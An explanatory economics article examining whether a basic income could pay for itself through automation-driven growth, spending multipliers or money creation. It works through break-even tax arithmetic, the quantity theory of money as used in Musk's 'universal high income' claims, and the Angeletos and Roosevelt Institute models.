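# Could automation make a basic income pay for itself? Effects on output, prices and rents

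## What it would mean for a basic income to pay for itself

A basic income is a regular cash payment to every person or household, with no means test and no work requirement. Researchers often use the slightly stricter definition in the Basic Income Earth Network's *About basic income*, which requires the payment to go to individuals rather than households. Proposals that meet this definition still differ in the size of the payment, how many existing benefits it would replace, and how it would be funded.

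Andrew Yang, who sought the Democratic nomination for US president in 2020, proposed paying every adult citizen $1,000 a month, largely as a response to automation. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that models tax policy, estimated that paying about 236 million adult citizens would cost $2.8 trillion a year. Many people dismiss a basic income because of sums like this. People who expect artificial intelligence and robots to make the economy far larger often reply that it would cost much less than it seems to, or nothing, because the money would come back. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "cost" and "come back" mean.

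### Gross cost and net cost

The gross cost of a basic income is the sum of all the payments. The net cost is the amount that net payers transfer to net recipients, counting each person's payment minus the taxes they pay to fund the program.

Suppose a country has three households, with incomes of $20,000, $60,000 and $100,000. The government pays each of them $12,000 and funds the payments with a new 20 percent flat tax on income.

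| Household income | Payment | New tax | Change in income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $4,000 | +$8,000 |
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | 0 |
| $100,000 | $12,000 | $20,000 | −$8,000 |

The gross cost is $36,000, a fifth of the country's income. The net cost is $8,000, a little over 4 percent of income, because most of the money comes straight back from the people who received it. The gap can be as wide in real countries. Widerquist and Arndt (2023), in *The Cost of Basic Income in the United Kingdom*, simulated a payment of £8,040 a year per adult and £4,020 per child, with recipients losing 50 pence of each pound they earned until they had paid back the whole grant. They estimated the net cost at about £45 billion a year, or 2 percent of GDP.

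The economist Scott Sumner objected to this way of counting in *The hardest problem in public policy* (Econlib, 2019). He argues that a means-tested benefit can have the same effect as a basic income. With the three households, the government could pay only the poorest one $8,000, reduce that payment by 20 cents for each extra dollar it earned up to $60,000, and tax income above $60,000 at 20 percent. Every household would end up with the same money as before and would still lose 20 cents of each extra dollar it earned, but the budget would show $8,000 of spending instead of $36,000. Sumner thinks the larger figure is the right one to use, because a basic income needs higher marginal tax rates (the share of an extra dollar of income that a person loses to tax). Those rates discourage work, and a small net cost does not reflect that.

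Sumner is right about the incentives, but the marginal rate measures them better than the gross cost does, since two programmes with identical incentives and results can have very different gross costs. The marginal rate also explains part of the low British estimate. A 50 percent rate takes the grant back quickly as income rises, and a lower rate would leave more people as net recipients and so raise the net cost.

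Netting only works, however, when somebody pays new taxes. A government that pays a basic income without raising taxes can subtract only the benefits it cancels, and has to recover the rest of the gross cost in some other way. A claim that a basic income needs no new taxes therefore has to be judged against the gross cost.

### What people mean by "pays for itself"

One version of the claim relies on a spending boom. Households spend the payments, businesses sell more and hire more, incomes rise, and the government collects more tax at existing rates. Angeletos, Lian and Wolf (2024) formalise this idea in *Can Deficits Finance Themselves?* They define the degree of self-financing as the fraction of a deficit that the government recovers without raising tax rates or cutting spending, either through a larger tax base or through inflation that reduces the real value of its debt. They study a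 one-off cheque to all households, funded by borrowing. A basic income is paid indefinitely, so the arithmetic is different.

A second version relies on growth from automation. If machines raise output, revenue rises at existing tax rates whether or not the government pays a basic income. The basic income did not cause this extra revenue, and pensions, health care and tax cuts have an equal claim on it. Such growth makes a basic income easier to afford, but the basic income pays for itself only in the weaker sense that the government need not raise tax rates to fund it.

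Inflation is the other channel in the definition by Angeletos and colleagues. Government bonds mostly promise a fixed (nominal) number of dollars, and inflation reduces what those dollars buy, which is their real value. If a government owes debt equal to one year's GDP and prices unexpectedly jump by 1 percent, the real value of the debt falls by about 1 percent of GDP, and bondholders bear the loss. The inflation has to be unexpected, because lenders who see it coming demand higher interest. Covering a payment of 11 percent of GDP this way would take about 12 percent unexpected inflation every year. Lenders would come to expect it, so debt erosion can't be a permanent source of funding.

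People also say that a basic income "pays for itself" when a particular tax, or the income from a publicly owned fund, would cover it. Such a funded payment may be good policy, but it does not pay for itself, because the cost falls on the people who pay the tax or who would otherwise have received the fund's income. Yang's plan was at least partly of this type. The Tax Foundation estimated that its five tax increases would have raised $1.3 trillion of the $2.8 trillion cost, mostly through a 10 percent value added tax. Below, "self-financing" means recovering the cost without new taxes, through extra revenue at existing rates or through the erosion of debt.

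### Prices, output and the two kinds of rent

If a government gives everyone $12,000, prices, wages, housing rents and the amount people choose to work may all change. Economists call analysis that lets all of these adjust together general equilibrium analysis. A trial that gives $12,000 to a thousand people scattered across a large city can show what they do with the money, but it may reveal little about what the same payment would do to a whole economy, because their spending is too small to change what anything costs.

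When customers have more money to spend, sellers can produce more or raise prices. Their response depends first on spare capacity, meaning workers, shops and machines that could produce more at little extra cost. A café with empty tables and an idle waiter can serve twenty more lunches at the old price, but a full café has to hire, expand or raise its prices.

Supply elasticity is the percentage rise in the quantity supplied when the price rises by one percent. Suppose households spend 6 percent more on some good. If its elasticity is 5, the price rises by about 1 percent and the quantity by about 5 percent, so most of the extra spending buys more of the good. If the elasticity is 0.5, the price rises by about 4 percent and the quantity by about 2 percent. If it is zero, as for land in the middle of a city, the price rises by the whole 6 percent and buyers get nothing extra. Capture is the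 part of a payment that reaches sellers or landlords through higher prices for the same goods. Incidence is the broader question of who ends up better or worse off once prices have settled, and it applies to the taxes that fund a basic income as well as to the payment.

The word "rent" can be confusing in this subject because it has two meanings. Housing rent is what a tenant pays for a home. Economic rent is income above what is needed to keep a resource in use. If a flat lets for $1,500 a month and the owner would accept as little as $900, then $600 of the housing rent is economic rent, which comes from the location. A company with no competitors also earns economic rent, even if it owns no buildings. Some writers on AI use "AI rents" more broadly to mean all the capital income that AI generates, including the ordinary return that investors need before they will build anything.

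### Two break-even conditions

The multiplier is the rise in total income caused by one unit of money given to households. It depends on the marginal propensity to consume (MPC), the share of an extra unit of income that a household spends. Suppose that share is 80 percent and that the government collects 30 cents of each extra dollar of income. A payment of $100 leads to $80 of spending, which becomes $80 of income for shopkeepers, their staff and their suppliers. They pay $24 in tax, keep $56 and spend $44.80 of it, and the rounds go on, each smaller than the last. Total income rises by about $182, so the multiplier is 1.82, and the treasury gets back about $55 of its $100. In general, writing t for the marginal tax rate across the whole economy:

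**multiplier = MPC / (1 − MPC × (1 − t))**

**share recovered = multiplier × t**

To recover the full cost through taxes, the treasury needs a multiplier of 1/t, which is about 3.3 at a tax rate t of 0.30. With a marginal propensity to consume of 0.5, the multiplier is only 0.77 and the treasury recovers 23 percent. The multiplier reaches 3.3 only if households spend every dollar, so that the money circulates until taxes have absorbed all of it. This is more plausible over a long period, since people who spend a fifth of a windfall in the first three months go on spending the rest for years. But this calculation assumes that each round of spending raises output. If sellers respond by raising prices, part of the extra income and tax revenue is only nominal.

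A permanent payment needs a different test, because the bill returns every year. If the payment costs b percent of GDP, then the extra revenue each year has to equal b, and the extra revenue is t times the rise in output:

**required permanent rise in output = b / t**

The usual yardstick for b is 11 percent of GDP, from Nayebi's *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2026). The paper uses it as the target in a model of how productive AI must become before the public share of its profits could fund a large transfer. The figure is the cost of paying every American adult $12,000 a year, as a share of 2024 GDP. The United States has about 267 million adults and its GDP that year was $29.3 trillion, so the payments come to $3.2 trillion, or 10.9 percent. Paying only citizens, as Yang proposed, would cost just under 10 percent. The 11 percent is a gross cost, and Nayebi calls it "a yardstick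 rather than a recommendation".

At a tax rate of 0.30, output would have to be permanently about 37 percent higher than otherwise for an 11 percent payment to pay for itself. An economy that grew one percentage point a year faster than before would take about 31 years to reach that level.

The rate of 0.30 is illustrative. Across the mostly rich countries of the OECD, taxes averaged 34.1 percent of GDP in 2024, from 18.3 percent in Mexico to 45.2 percent in Denmark, according to the OECD (2025). The American figure was 25.2 percent in 2023, in OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2024* (2024). These are average rates, and what counts here is the marginal one, the extra revenue from an extra dollar of output. The two can differ, since income taxes take a larger slice as incomes rise and spending on unemployment benefits falls in a boom. Angeletos and colleagues assume 33 cents per dollar for the United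 States, well above the American average rate. Using average rates as a rough guide, the two conditions look like this:

| | Tax rate | Multiplier for full recovery | Permanent rise in output to cover 11% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, average | 0.252 | 4.0 | 44% |
| Illustrative rate | 0.30 | 3.3 | 37% |
| OECD average | 0.341 | 2.9 | 32% |
| Denmark, average | 0.452 | 2.2 | 24% |

High-tax countries have an easier test, because more of any boom flows to the treasury without a change in the law.

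A 2017 study from the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, is among the most optimistic. It estimated that giving every adult $12,000 a year, paid for entirely by federal borrowing, would raise GDP by 12.6 to 13.1 percent over eight years, or about $2.5 trillion, before the effect began to fade (World Economic Forum, 2017). If the government collected 30 cents of each added dollar of GDP, it would take in $750 billion a year, roughly a quarter of what the payments would cost.

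The 37 percent figure rests on two assumptions that favour the payment. The first is that the payment stays fixed in real terms while the economy grows. If it instead rose with GDP, staying at 11 percent, output would have to rise by b / (t − b), or 58 percent. The second is that all other public spending stays the same, although teachers' and nurses' pay rises as an economy gets richer. The rise in GDP also has to be real. If GDP rose by 37 percent only because prices did, the treasury would collect 37 percent more dollars but would need all the extra money to buy what it bought before, leaving nothing for the payment.

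Disagreements about basic income and automation are mostly about which of these quantities will move, and how far. Some people expect automation to produce so many cheap goods that the government can pay everyone without causing inflation. Others expect households to spend the payments and businesses with idle capacity to meet the demand, so that tax on the extra income recovers the money. A third group doubts that the money will return by itself, because it expects the gains from automation to go to the owners of machines and software. It concludes that governments must tax those profits or own a share of the assets. Sceptics expect landlords and other sellers to raise their prices until they receive much of the payment.

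## The view that automated production keeps the payments from causing inflation

Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing humanoid robots, is the best-known person to argue that automation would let a government pay everyone without raising prices. On 17 April 2026 he wrote on X that the best response to unemployment caused by AI was a "universal HIGH INCOME" paid by federal cheque. He expected no inflation, because the output of AI and robots would grow "far in excess of the increase in the money supply". In a later exchange quoted by the monetary reformer Ellen Brown, he accepted that in a normal economy new money only raises the price of existing goods. But if robots greatly raise output, he wrote, the government "MUST issue dollars to people" or there will be "massive disinflation".

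Pringle (2025), in *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the 'insanely high'*, reported Musk's guess that output would grow faster than the money supply within three years, after which prices would fall and interest rates would go to zero. In July 2026 Musk told *The Economist* that the Treasury could "issue people checks" if AI removed most of the need for human labour. Barrington (2026), in *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington*, pointed out that he gave no amount, eligibility rules, source of funds or timetable.

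Brown, who founded the Public Banking Institute, offers a monetary theory that is missing from Musk's posts. Banks create nearly all of today's money when they make loans, so the money supply grows only if somebody goes further into debt. Machines replace workers but do not buy food or clothes. Brown therefore expects "too little money chasing too many goods". Companies would fail to find customers, lay off more staff and go bankrupt, as in the 1930s. Brown proposes that the Treasury create money itself, free of interest, and share it out evenly, much as Abraham Lincoln's government paid its bills with "greenbacks".

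### The argument as an equation

Musk and Brown both rely on the quantity theory of money, which OMFIF's *US inflation surge is harbinger of what's to come* (2021) writes in its usual form:

**M × V = P × Y**

In the equation MV = PY, M is the amount of money, V is its velocity (how many times a year the average dollar is spent), P is the price level and Y is real output. The left side is total spending and the right side is the value of everything sold. If velocity holds steady and output grows faster than money, prices must fall.

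Suppose an economy produces 1,000 units of goods a year at $1 each, and people hold $500, which they spend twice a year. Robots then raise output by 10 percent, to 1,100 units. If the government creates $25 and hands it out, people hold $525 and spend $1,050, and the average price falls to about 95 cents. If it creates $50 instead, the average price stays at $1. In a year without growth, the same $50 would raise prices by 10 percent.

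The economist Robert MacCulloch, writing in Breaking Views NZ (2025), compared an earlier version of Musk's claim with Milton Friedman's rule that money should grow at the long-run growth rate of output. Prices are stable under Friedman's rule and fall under Musk's, so a government could create money faster than Musk's version implies, and use it for payments, without causing inflation. The money it can create each year without inflation, as a share of the previous year's GDP, equals the growth rate of output divided by the velocity of money. In the example, that is 10 percent divided by 2, or 5 percent of GDP.

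The conclusion that a large payment would cause no inflation and cost nobody anything is true only if output grows very fast, people don't start spending their money faster, and a steady price level means that nobody has lost anything. The first two conditions are forecasts, and the third is a mistake about what money does.

### How fast output would have to grow

Musk's forecasts differ widely. In March 2026 he said that the economy would be ten times its current size in ten years, which means growth of 26 percent a year. In September he wrote that AI and robots would "more than double the global economy in less than 10 years" (Phillips 2026, *Musk Said AI Would Double the World Economy*). Doubling in ten years takes growth of 7.2 percent a year. At a velocity of 2, the government could create money worth 13 percent of GDP a year without causing inflation on the March forecast, and 3.6 percent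 on the September one. Only the March figure would cover the 11 percent payment used as a yardstick above. A lower velocity would allow more money creation.

If banks went on lending as they do now, they would take up much of that room by creating money themselves, and the Treasury could issue only the remainder. Brown's plan therefore needs tight limits on bank lending, which would make it harder for people to get mortgages and for businesses to borrow to expand. The plan may not be interest-free either. People would deposit their Treasury money in banks, adding to the reserves that banks hold at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which pays interest on them. If the Fed kept paying that interest, the government would in effect be borrowing at the short-term interest rate, but if it stopped, it would lose its main tool for raising interest rates when prices rise.

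AI has not yet pushed growth close to Musk's rates. US consumer prices were rising by 3.4 percent when Barrington wrote in September 2026. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, call AI's economic impact outside narrow uses such as coding "disappointing" so far. They blame slow adoption, the dip in productivity that often follows a new technology, and the time firms need to reorganise their work. They still expect growth could accelerate sharply.

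In their model, output needs both physical equipment and the thinking that directs it, which can come from people or AI. The essential input that grows most slowly limits output. If AI takes over only some essential tasks, output rises for a while, and then human work becomes the bottleneck. If AI takes over all of them, the bottleneck becomes machines, including robots and computing power. Companies can keep building machines, so growth can stay high. Growing output tenfold in a decade therefore requires full automation and an enormous stock of robots. Tesla began early production of its Optimus robot in October 2026 and aims to make about 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to *Meet Elon Musk's AI version of universal basic income* (Gioino, 2026). That is about a million robots a year, for a country with some 170 million workers.

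Steve Hanke, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks that cost will prevent much of this. He told Business Insider that AI is "very resource-intensive" and needs "huge amounts of water, power, and physical capital", according to TechSpot's *Economist Steve Hanke says AI won't destroy most jobs* (2026). He expects AI to cost more than the workers it would replace, and dismisses the idea that the best systems will be nearly free. But Musk's claim about inflation does not require AI to be free. Railways and power stations also needed huge amounts of capital, and they still raised output. AI only has to be cheaper than the alternative in enough tasks, and its price may keep falling, as the Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang argues. Hanke's objection is strong against Musk's prediction that money will not matter by 2036, fairly strong against 26 percent growth, and much weaker against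 a forecast of a few extra percentage points a year.

*Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, agrees that AI will push prices down but disputes the output premise. It argues that the payment would lead people to work less just when they should be looking for new jobs, and so cause the joblessness it was meant to relieve. Growiec and colleagues report that trials of unconditional payments generally find limited effects on work, which partly answers this objection. Lost working hours also matter less as machines do more of the producing. The transition is still a problem, because a large payment now would arrive before the robots that are supposed to supply the goods. US unemployment was 4.3 percent in April 2026, according to an article from the Hoover Institution, so people still do most of the work.

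### Whether people would spend money at the same speed

Hanke told Fortune (2022) that the quantity theory is "the truth, an identity". He is right that the equation always holds, but only because economists calculate velocity by dividing total spending by the amount of money. They therefore cannot use it to predict prices unless they can also predict velocity.

Velocity can change. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve created money on a historic scale, but people and banks held on to the extra money and inflation stayed low. Vague, in *Rapid money supply growth does not cause inflation*, attributes the low inflation mainly to weak demand. Broughel (2023), in *How the quantity theory of money helps us understand financial markets*, concludes that stable prices require the money supply to respond to changes in how much cash people want to hold.

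In the example above, suppose the government creates $25 and people also begin to spend each dollar 2.2 times a year instead of twice. Total spending becomes $1,155. Output is still 10 percent higher, but this modest change in spending habits makes the price rise 5 percent, to $1.05, instead of falling 5 percent.

Velocity could rise or fall, depending on whether Musk is right about output. If he is right and prices fall, people would have a reason to delay purchases, and velocity would drop. It could drop further if income moved from workers to wealthy machine owners who save most of it. The government could then create more money than the simple example allows, and Brown would be right that the payments sustain consumer spending. If output fell short and prices began to rise, people would hurry to spend before their money lost value, and velocity would rise. The assumptions about output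 and velocity therefore tend to fail together, and by then the government would have promised the payments.

Sanjeev Sanyal, a former principal economic adviser to India's finance ministry, made a related objection on X, as Pavithran reports in *'Best way' to handle mass AI layoffs?*. He said Musk was repeating the old error of assuming a fixed number of jobs and a fixed amount of demand. If people's wants were limited, he argued, modern economies would already have run out of both jobs and inflation. Sanyal is persuasive about jobs, but Musk's argument about prices can hold even if wants are unlimited. Spending depends on how much money people have and how fast they spend it, and someone who wants a yacht but has $500 cannot push up the price of yachts. Growing wants can still increase spending, though, because people can borrow, and banks create money when they lend. The central bank would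 still have to restrain spending through higher interest rates, or the government through taxes.

The basic-income scholar Karl Widerquist supports a high basic income but reaches the same conclusion. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, he calls Musk's prediction about inflation possible but "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking", and says nobody can count on it year after year. He expects that governments will need to tax wealthier people to offset everyone else's extra spending.

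Central banks have other defences against deflation besides cheques. They can cut interest rates or buy bonds to get more money into circulation. Direct payments become more useful once rates are at zero and banks still do not lend. Falling prices are also not always a disaster. If robots halve the cost of making a chair, the maker can halve the price and still earn a profit. Brown's spiral begins instead when prices fall because customers have no money. Most of the commentators Pringle cites expect AI to make prices rise more slowly, not fall.

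### What a steady price level leaves out

The price level is an average, so it can stay flat while some prices rise steeply. Suppose households spend 70 percent of their budgets on things robots can make and 30 percent on housing. If the robot-made goods become 10 percent cheaper and rents rise 20 percent, the average price falls 1 percent. But the cost of living rises 5 percent for a tenant who spends half her income on housing and half on robot-made goods. The American Spectator's *When Billionaires Abolish Economics* criticises Musk for treating prices as a simple ratio of money to goods. That ratio is misleading partly because it hides these differences.

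Asked how everyone could afford a penthouse, Musk replied that AI and robots would mean "everyone can have a penthouse if they want", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes 'Universal High Income' to Combat Rising AI Unemployment*. Robots could build more towers at lower cost, but views of a particular park would still be limited. The equation does not determine which prices rise, and automation may make land and other scarce things more expensive even if the average price falls.

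The more basic difficulty is that money is a claim on goods, and creating more claims does not create more goods. In the example, output rose to 1,100 units. If the government had created no money, the price would have dropped to about 91 cents, and people with $1,000 to spend would have bought all 1,100 units. If it had created $100 and given the money away, the price would have stayed at $1. The recipients would have bought 100 units with their new dollars, leaving 1,000 for everyone else.

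The payment in this example causes no inflation, but automation does not make it free. It is a transfer that costs 50 units, and the cost falls on people who would otherwise have gained from lower prices, in proportion to how much they spend. If everyone receives an equal share of the $50, people with low incomes gain overall and people with high incomes lose, which is roughly what a flat tax would do. That may be a good outcome, and the payment may be easier to pass into law than a tax because the people who lose are never sent a bill.

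Falling prices would also ease the public debt less than Musk suggests. In the example without new money, prices fall by 9 percent, so repaying a fixed debt takes about 10 percent more goods. Output also rises by 10 percent, so the debt stays the same size relative to the economy. Any relief would have to come from lower interest rates.

### How long growth would take to cover a fixed payment

A government could leave the money supply alone and wait for growth to bring in enough tax. This version of the argument is more solid than the monetary one. It needs the break-even formula from the previous section: a payment worth 11 percent of today's GDP needs output about 37 percent higher than otherwise, if the government collects 30 cents of each extra dollar. Set today's GDP at 100, suppose it would have stayed there without AI, and let AI add 3 percentage points of growth a year:

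| Years of faster growth | GDP | Payment, % of GDP | Extra tax revenue | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 11.0 | 0 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 115.9 | 9.5 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 134.4 | 8.2 | 10.3 | 0.7 |
| 11 | 138.4 | 7.9 | 11.5 | none |

The extra revenue matches the payment after ten to eleven years. With 8 extra percentage points of growth, it would take about four years. Musk's September forecast implies about 5 points more than ordinary American growth of 2 percent, which would shorten the time to six years. Under his March forecast, it would take less than two.

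Sanyal also warned that a universal high income "will bankrupt any government that attempts it", as the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots* reported. The table's figures suggest that the risk depends on growth. A government that started paying at once and borrowed the shortfall would add about 56 percent of today's GDP to its debt before breaking even with 3 extra points of growth, and about 18 percent with 8 extra points, excluding interest. With no extra growth, it would add 110 percent in ten years, and the debt would keep rising. A government that borrows in its own currency can always create the money to repay, so inflation would be more likely than default, but the warning would be just as serious. The best response is to start with a small payment and raise it only after the growth has arrived.

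The payment becomes affordable because it shrinks relative to the economy. By the time tax revenue covers it, it has fallen to about 8 percent of GDP, or less if the economy would have grown anyway. A payment fixed at $12,000 a year in real terms still buys as much as before, but in an economy 37 percent richer, it is worth what $8,800 is now relative to other people's incomes.

Widerquist and the economist Jack Rossbach estimate that the cost of a basic income just large enough to end official poverty in the United States has already fallen from over 9 percent of GDP half a century ago to 2.67 percent today. This must be a net cost, since paying every American a poverty-line income would take a far larger share of GDP before accounting for taxes. The fall shows that decades of ordinary growth can make a fixed standard much cheaper to guarantee, though it has not led the United States to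 adopt a basic income.

A payment that rises with GDP, by contrast, takes the same share of revenue however much the economy grows. At 11 percent of GDP and a tax rate of 30 percent, that share is 11 of every 30 dollars the government collects. Such a payment broke even at 58 percent more output in the earlier calculation only because the calculation froze all other government spending. Under that freeze, with 3 extra percentage points of growth a year, other public spending would fall from 30 percent of GDP to 19 percent over about fifteen years.

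Growiec and colleagues warn that a payment fixed in money terms would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy. They recommend linking it to output or to income from capital, but expect owners of capital to lobby against the link. The investor Vinod Khosla made a similar point when he said Musk's forecast about money would come true "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*).

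Musk promises a high income, which would be harder to fund than a basic one. He has named no figure, but $50,000 a year for each of 267 million American adults would cost $13.4 trillion, or 46 percent of 2024 GDP. Revenue at existing tax rates would cover it once output was about two and a half times what it would otherwise be. Output would reach that level in nearly nineteen years on his September forecast, and in between four and five years on his March forecast.

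These waiting times hold only if every dollar of extra revenue goes to the payment. If half of it went to other programmes, output would have to be 73 percent higher to fund the 11 percent payment. That would take nearly nineteen years at 3 extra points of growth, and about seven at 8. If other public spending grew as fast as GDP, no extra revenue would be left for the payment at any rate of growth.

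The average tax rate may also fall. Growiec and colleagues expect the share of income going to workers to drop steeply if AI can do every essential task, and many countries tax wages more heavily than income from capital. If workers receive 60 percent of income and pay tax at 35 percent, while owners of capital receive 40 percent and pay 22.5 percent, tax revenue is 30 percent of GDP. If output then rises by 37 percent while the workers' share falls to 40 percent, the average tax rate drops to 27.5 percent. The extra revenue is 7.6 percent of the original GDP, instead of the 11 percent that an unchanged tax rate would raise. Output would have to rise by 49 percent to cover the payment, or by 82 percent if all income went to capital.

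A government could make up the difference by taxing capital more, but Growiec and colleagues think this would be hard without international cooperation because capital moves abroad much more easily than workers do. With that tax, growth alone would no longer be funding the payment.

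## The view that spending the payments brings the money back

Some supporters of a basic income do not want to wait for growth from automation. They expect the payments to increase spending so much that the money returns as tax, which can happen only if the economy has enough spare capacity.

### Where each dollar goes

The table follows a borrowed $100 through the spending rounds described earlier, this time assuming that households spend 90 percent of any extra income and that each extra dollar is taxed at 30 cents. In each later round, the money in hand is the previous round's income after tax.

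| Round | Money in hand | Saved | Spent, becoming income | Tax on that income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.00 | $10.00 | $90.00 | $27.00 |
| 2 | $63.00 | $6.30 | $56.70 | $17.01 |
| 3 | $39.69 | $3.97 | $35.72 | $10.72 |
| 4 | $25.00 | $2.50 | $22.50 | $6.75 |
| All later rounds | $42.58 | $4.26 | $38.32 | $11.49 |
| Total | $270.27 | $27.03 | $243.24 | $72.97 |

Every dollar ends up either in the treasury or in somebody's savings. Here the treasury gets back $73, and the $27 that people have saved matches the $27 that the government still owes. Angeletos and colleagues write the treasury's share, which is the multiplier times the tax rate, as a single formula:

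**ν = τ × MPC / (1 − MPC × (1 − τ))**

Here ν (nu) is the degree of self-financing, and τ is the marginal tax rate. With τ at 0.30, the treasury recovers 23 percent of the payments at an MPC of 0.5, as before, 73 percent at 0.9 and 100 percent at 1. It can never recover more than 100 percent, because households cannot go on spending more than they receive. In practice, spending on imports also reduces the recovery, because that money becomes income in other countries.

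### What happens if the government waits to raise taxes

The marginal propensity to consume (MPC) depends on the period over which spending is measured. Households spend a fifth of a windfall in the first three months, and if only that spending is counted, the formula gives a recovery of only 7 percent of the payments. The share recovered rises as households spend the rest, so it depends on how much they spend before the government raises taxes to pay off the debt.

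Angeletos and colleagues study this in a model of the whole economy. Two of its features let a deficit raise output. Firms change their prices only occasionally, so they meet extra demand partly by producing more. Households also don't save the whole cheque for the tax increase that will follow. A household that lived for ever, could always borrow and planned perfectly would save it all, so the cheque would not affect spending, a result economists call Ricardian equivalence. Real households run short of cash and give little thought to distant taxes, so they spend much of the money.

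In the model, the government borrows to send every household one cheque and promises to raise taxes later by whatever it takes to bring the debt back to normal. The central bank holds the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) constant. The later the tax increase, the less it discourages spending now and the more rounds of spending take place before it. As the delay grows, ν rises towards one and the promised tax increase shrinks towards zero.

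If even a small fraction of households planned over an infinite future, a later slump would cancel the boom and ν would fall to zero. Angeletos and colleagues reply that such households are hard to find, since studies show that even rich people with plenty of cash spend windfalls fairly quickly. This is a good reply, but it makes the theorem's result depend on measured spending habits rather than on theory alone.

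They therefore fit the model to evidence on how households spend windfalls, how often firms change prices and how governments respond to debt. Estimates of the government response vary a lot. For each extra dollar of debt, a government might raise taxes by 8.5, 2.6 or 0.4 cents a quarter, which is roughly like waiting three, six or eleven years before raising them. At the fastest speed, each dollar of the cheque adds $1.11 of output, which at their tax rate of 33 cents per dollar returns about 37 percent of the cost. At the slowest, the government recovers up to 95 percent. If households spread their spending over more years, as some evidence suggests, the recovery is smaller but still substantial.

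In the model, the share of the recovery that comes from inflation instead of tax is:

**share from inflation = κD / (κD + τ)**

Here D is government debt relative to output, and κ measures how strongly a boom pushes up prices. With the paper's main values (κ = 0.0062, D = 1.04 and τ = 0.33), inflation accounts for about 2 percent of the money recovered. If κ is 0.1, near the top of estimates for the years after the pandemic, inflation accounts for about a fifth. When prices are stickier (κ is lower), a larger share comes from tax on real output.

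All this assumes a patient central bank. If the bank raises interest rates by more than inflation has risen, households postpone spending, the boom weakens, and the government pays more interest on its debt. This table gives the largest share of a cheque that Angeletos and colleagues find the government could recover, for different central banks:

| How strongly a boom raises prices | Bank raises rates 1 point per point of inflation | 1.25 points | 1.5 points |
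|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Twice as strongly | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| Sixteen times as strongly | 100% | 22% | 13% |

Textbooks commonly describe central banks as responding by 1.5 points. The cheque can still pay for itself under such a bank, but only if prices barely react. Angeletos and colleagues therefore expect self-financing only when there is enough slack for demand to raise output without much inflation. In a companion paper, *Deficits and Inflation*, Angeletos, Lian and Wolf (2024) estimate that American pandemic cheques raised inflation by no more than half as much as a rival theory predicts, with the effect spread over a couple of years.

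### Why a yearly payment is harder than a single cheque

A basic income is paid indefinitely, but a single payment shows how the arithmetic works. With a tax rate of 30 percent, a payment worth 1 percent of GDP pays for itself if it adds output worth 3.33 percent of one year's GDP in total. A four-year boom would achieve this if it raised output by 1.33 percent in the first year, then by 1, 0.67 and 0.33 percent. People would work harder during the boom, and the tax on the extra output would repay the debt. The economy would then return to its old path.

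If the government sends the same cheque every year, the booms overlap, so output is 2.33 percent above its old path in the second year, 3 percent in the third, and 3.33 percent from the fourth year onwards. For a payment of 11 percent of GDP, output would have to stay 37 percent higher, as calculated earlier. Overtime and busier shops can produce a temporary boom, but keeping output higher permanently requires people and machines that would otherwise stand idle year after year.

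The United States does not have enough idle labour to raise output by 37 percent. Even if the unemployed 4.3 percent of the labour force all found work of average productivity, output would rise by only about 4.5 percent, and the extra tax would fund a payment of roughly $1,500 a year to each adult. Some people who are not looking for work might also take jobs, but they could not plausibly supply most of the 37 percent.

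Inflation is the other difficulty. In the model of Angeletos and colleagues, inflation this quarter equals κ times the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level, plus almost all of the inflation that firms expect next quarter. A short boom hardly moves prices, because firms expect it to end. If output stayed 1 percent above normal permanently, the same equation would give inflation of more than 10 percent a year, because every firm would expect its costs to keep rising. The tax on that extra output would cover a payment of only about $330 a year per adult.

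The exact inflation figure depends heavily on the assumption that firms look very far ahead. But inflation would certainly rise, and central banks would raise interest rates long before it reached that figure. The finding that a cheque can be 95 percent self-financing therefore does not apply to a basic income, unless the economy would otherwise run permanently below capacity.

### The Roosevelt Institute simulation

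Some economists do think economies can run below capacity for decades. Nikiforos, Steinbaum and Zezza (2017), in *Modeling the Macroeconomic Effects of a Universal Basic Income*, made that assumption in the Roosevelt Institute study mentioned earlier. They simulated three payments in the United States, phased in over four years, and compared GDP after eight years with a forecast that had no payment:

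| Monthly payment | Yearly cost | GDP after eight years if the government borrows |
|---|---|---|
| $250 per child under 16 | $208 billion | +0.79% |
| $500 per adult | $1,495 billion | +6.5% |
| $1,000 per adult | $2,990 billion | +12.56% |

They used a model from the Levy Economics Institute in which total demand determines output. In the model, growth speeds up for a few years and then returns to its earlier rate, leaving GDP permanently higher.

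When taxes on households pay for the same programmes, GDP does not change in the model, because it treats all households as one and the taxes cancel the payments. Another version assumes that the poorest fifth of households spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and the richest 1 percent spend 30 cents, so moving $100 from the richest group to the poorest adds $60 of spending at once. In this version, the $1,000 payment raises GDP by 2.62 percent, according to Morris (2017), in *Universal Basic Income Could Grow the U.S. Economy by an Extra 12.5%*. Average tax rates would go up by 11 percentage points for the middle fifth of households and 35 points for the top 1 percent, and the new revenue would exceed everything households paid in federal tax in 2013.

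Even the favourable version, funded by borrowing, does not pay for itself. After eight years the government deficit is still about 9.1 percent of GDP larger, so most of the cost remains. People who cite the study for its growth figure often leave this out. Roosevelt Forward's *When and How Unconditional Cash Can Grow the Economy* (2019) also points out that the study did not examine Andrew Yang's plan. The simulated payments came on top of existing benefits, and the tax-funded versions used progressive taxes.

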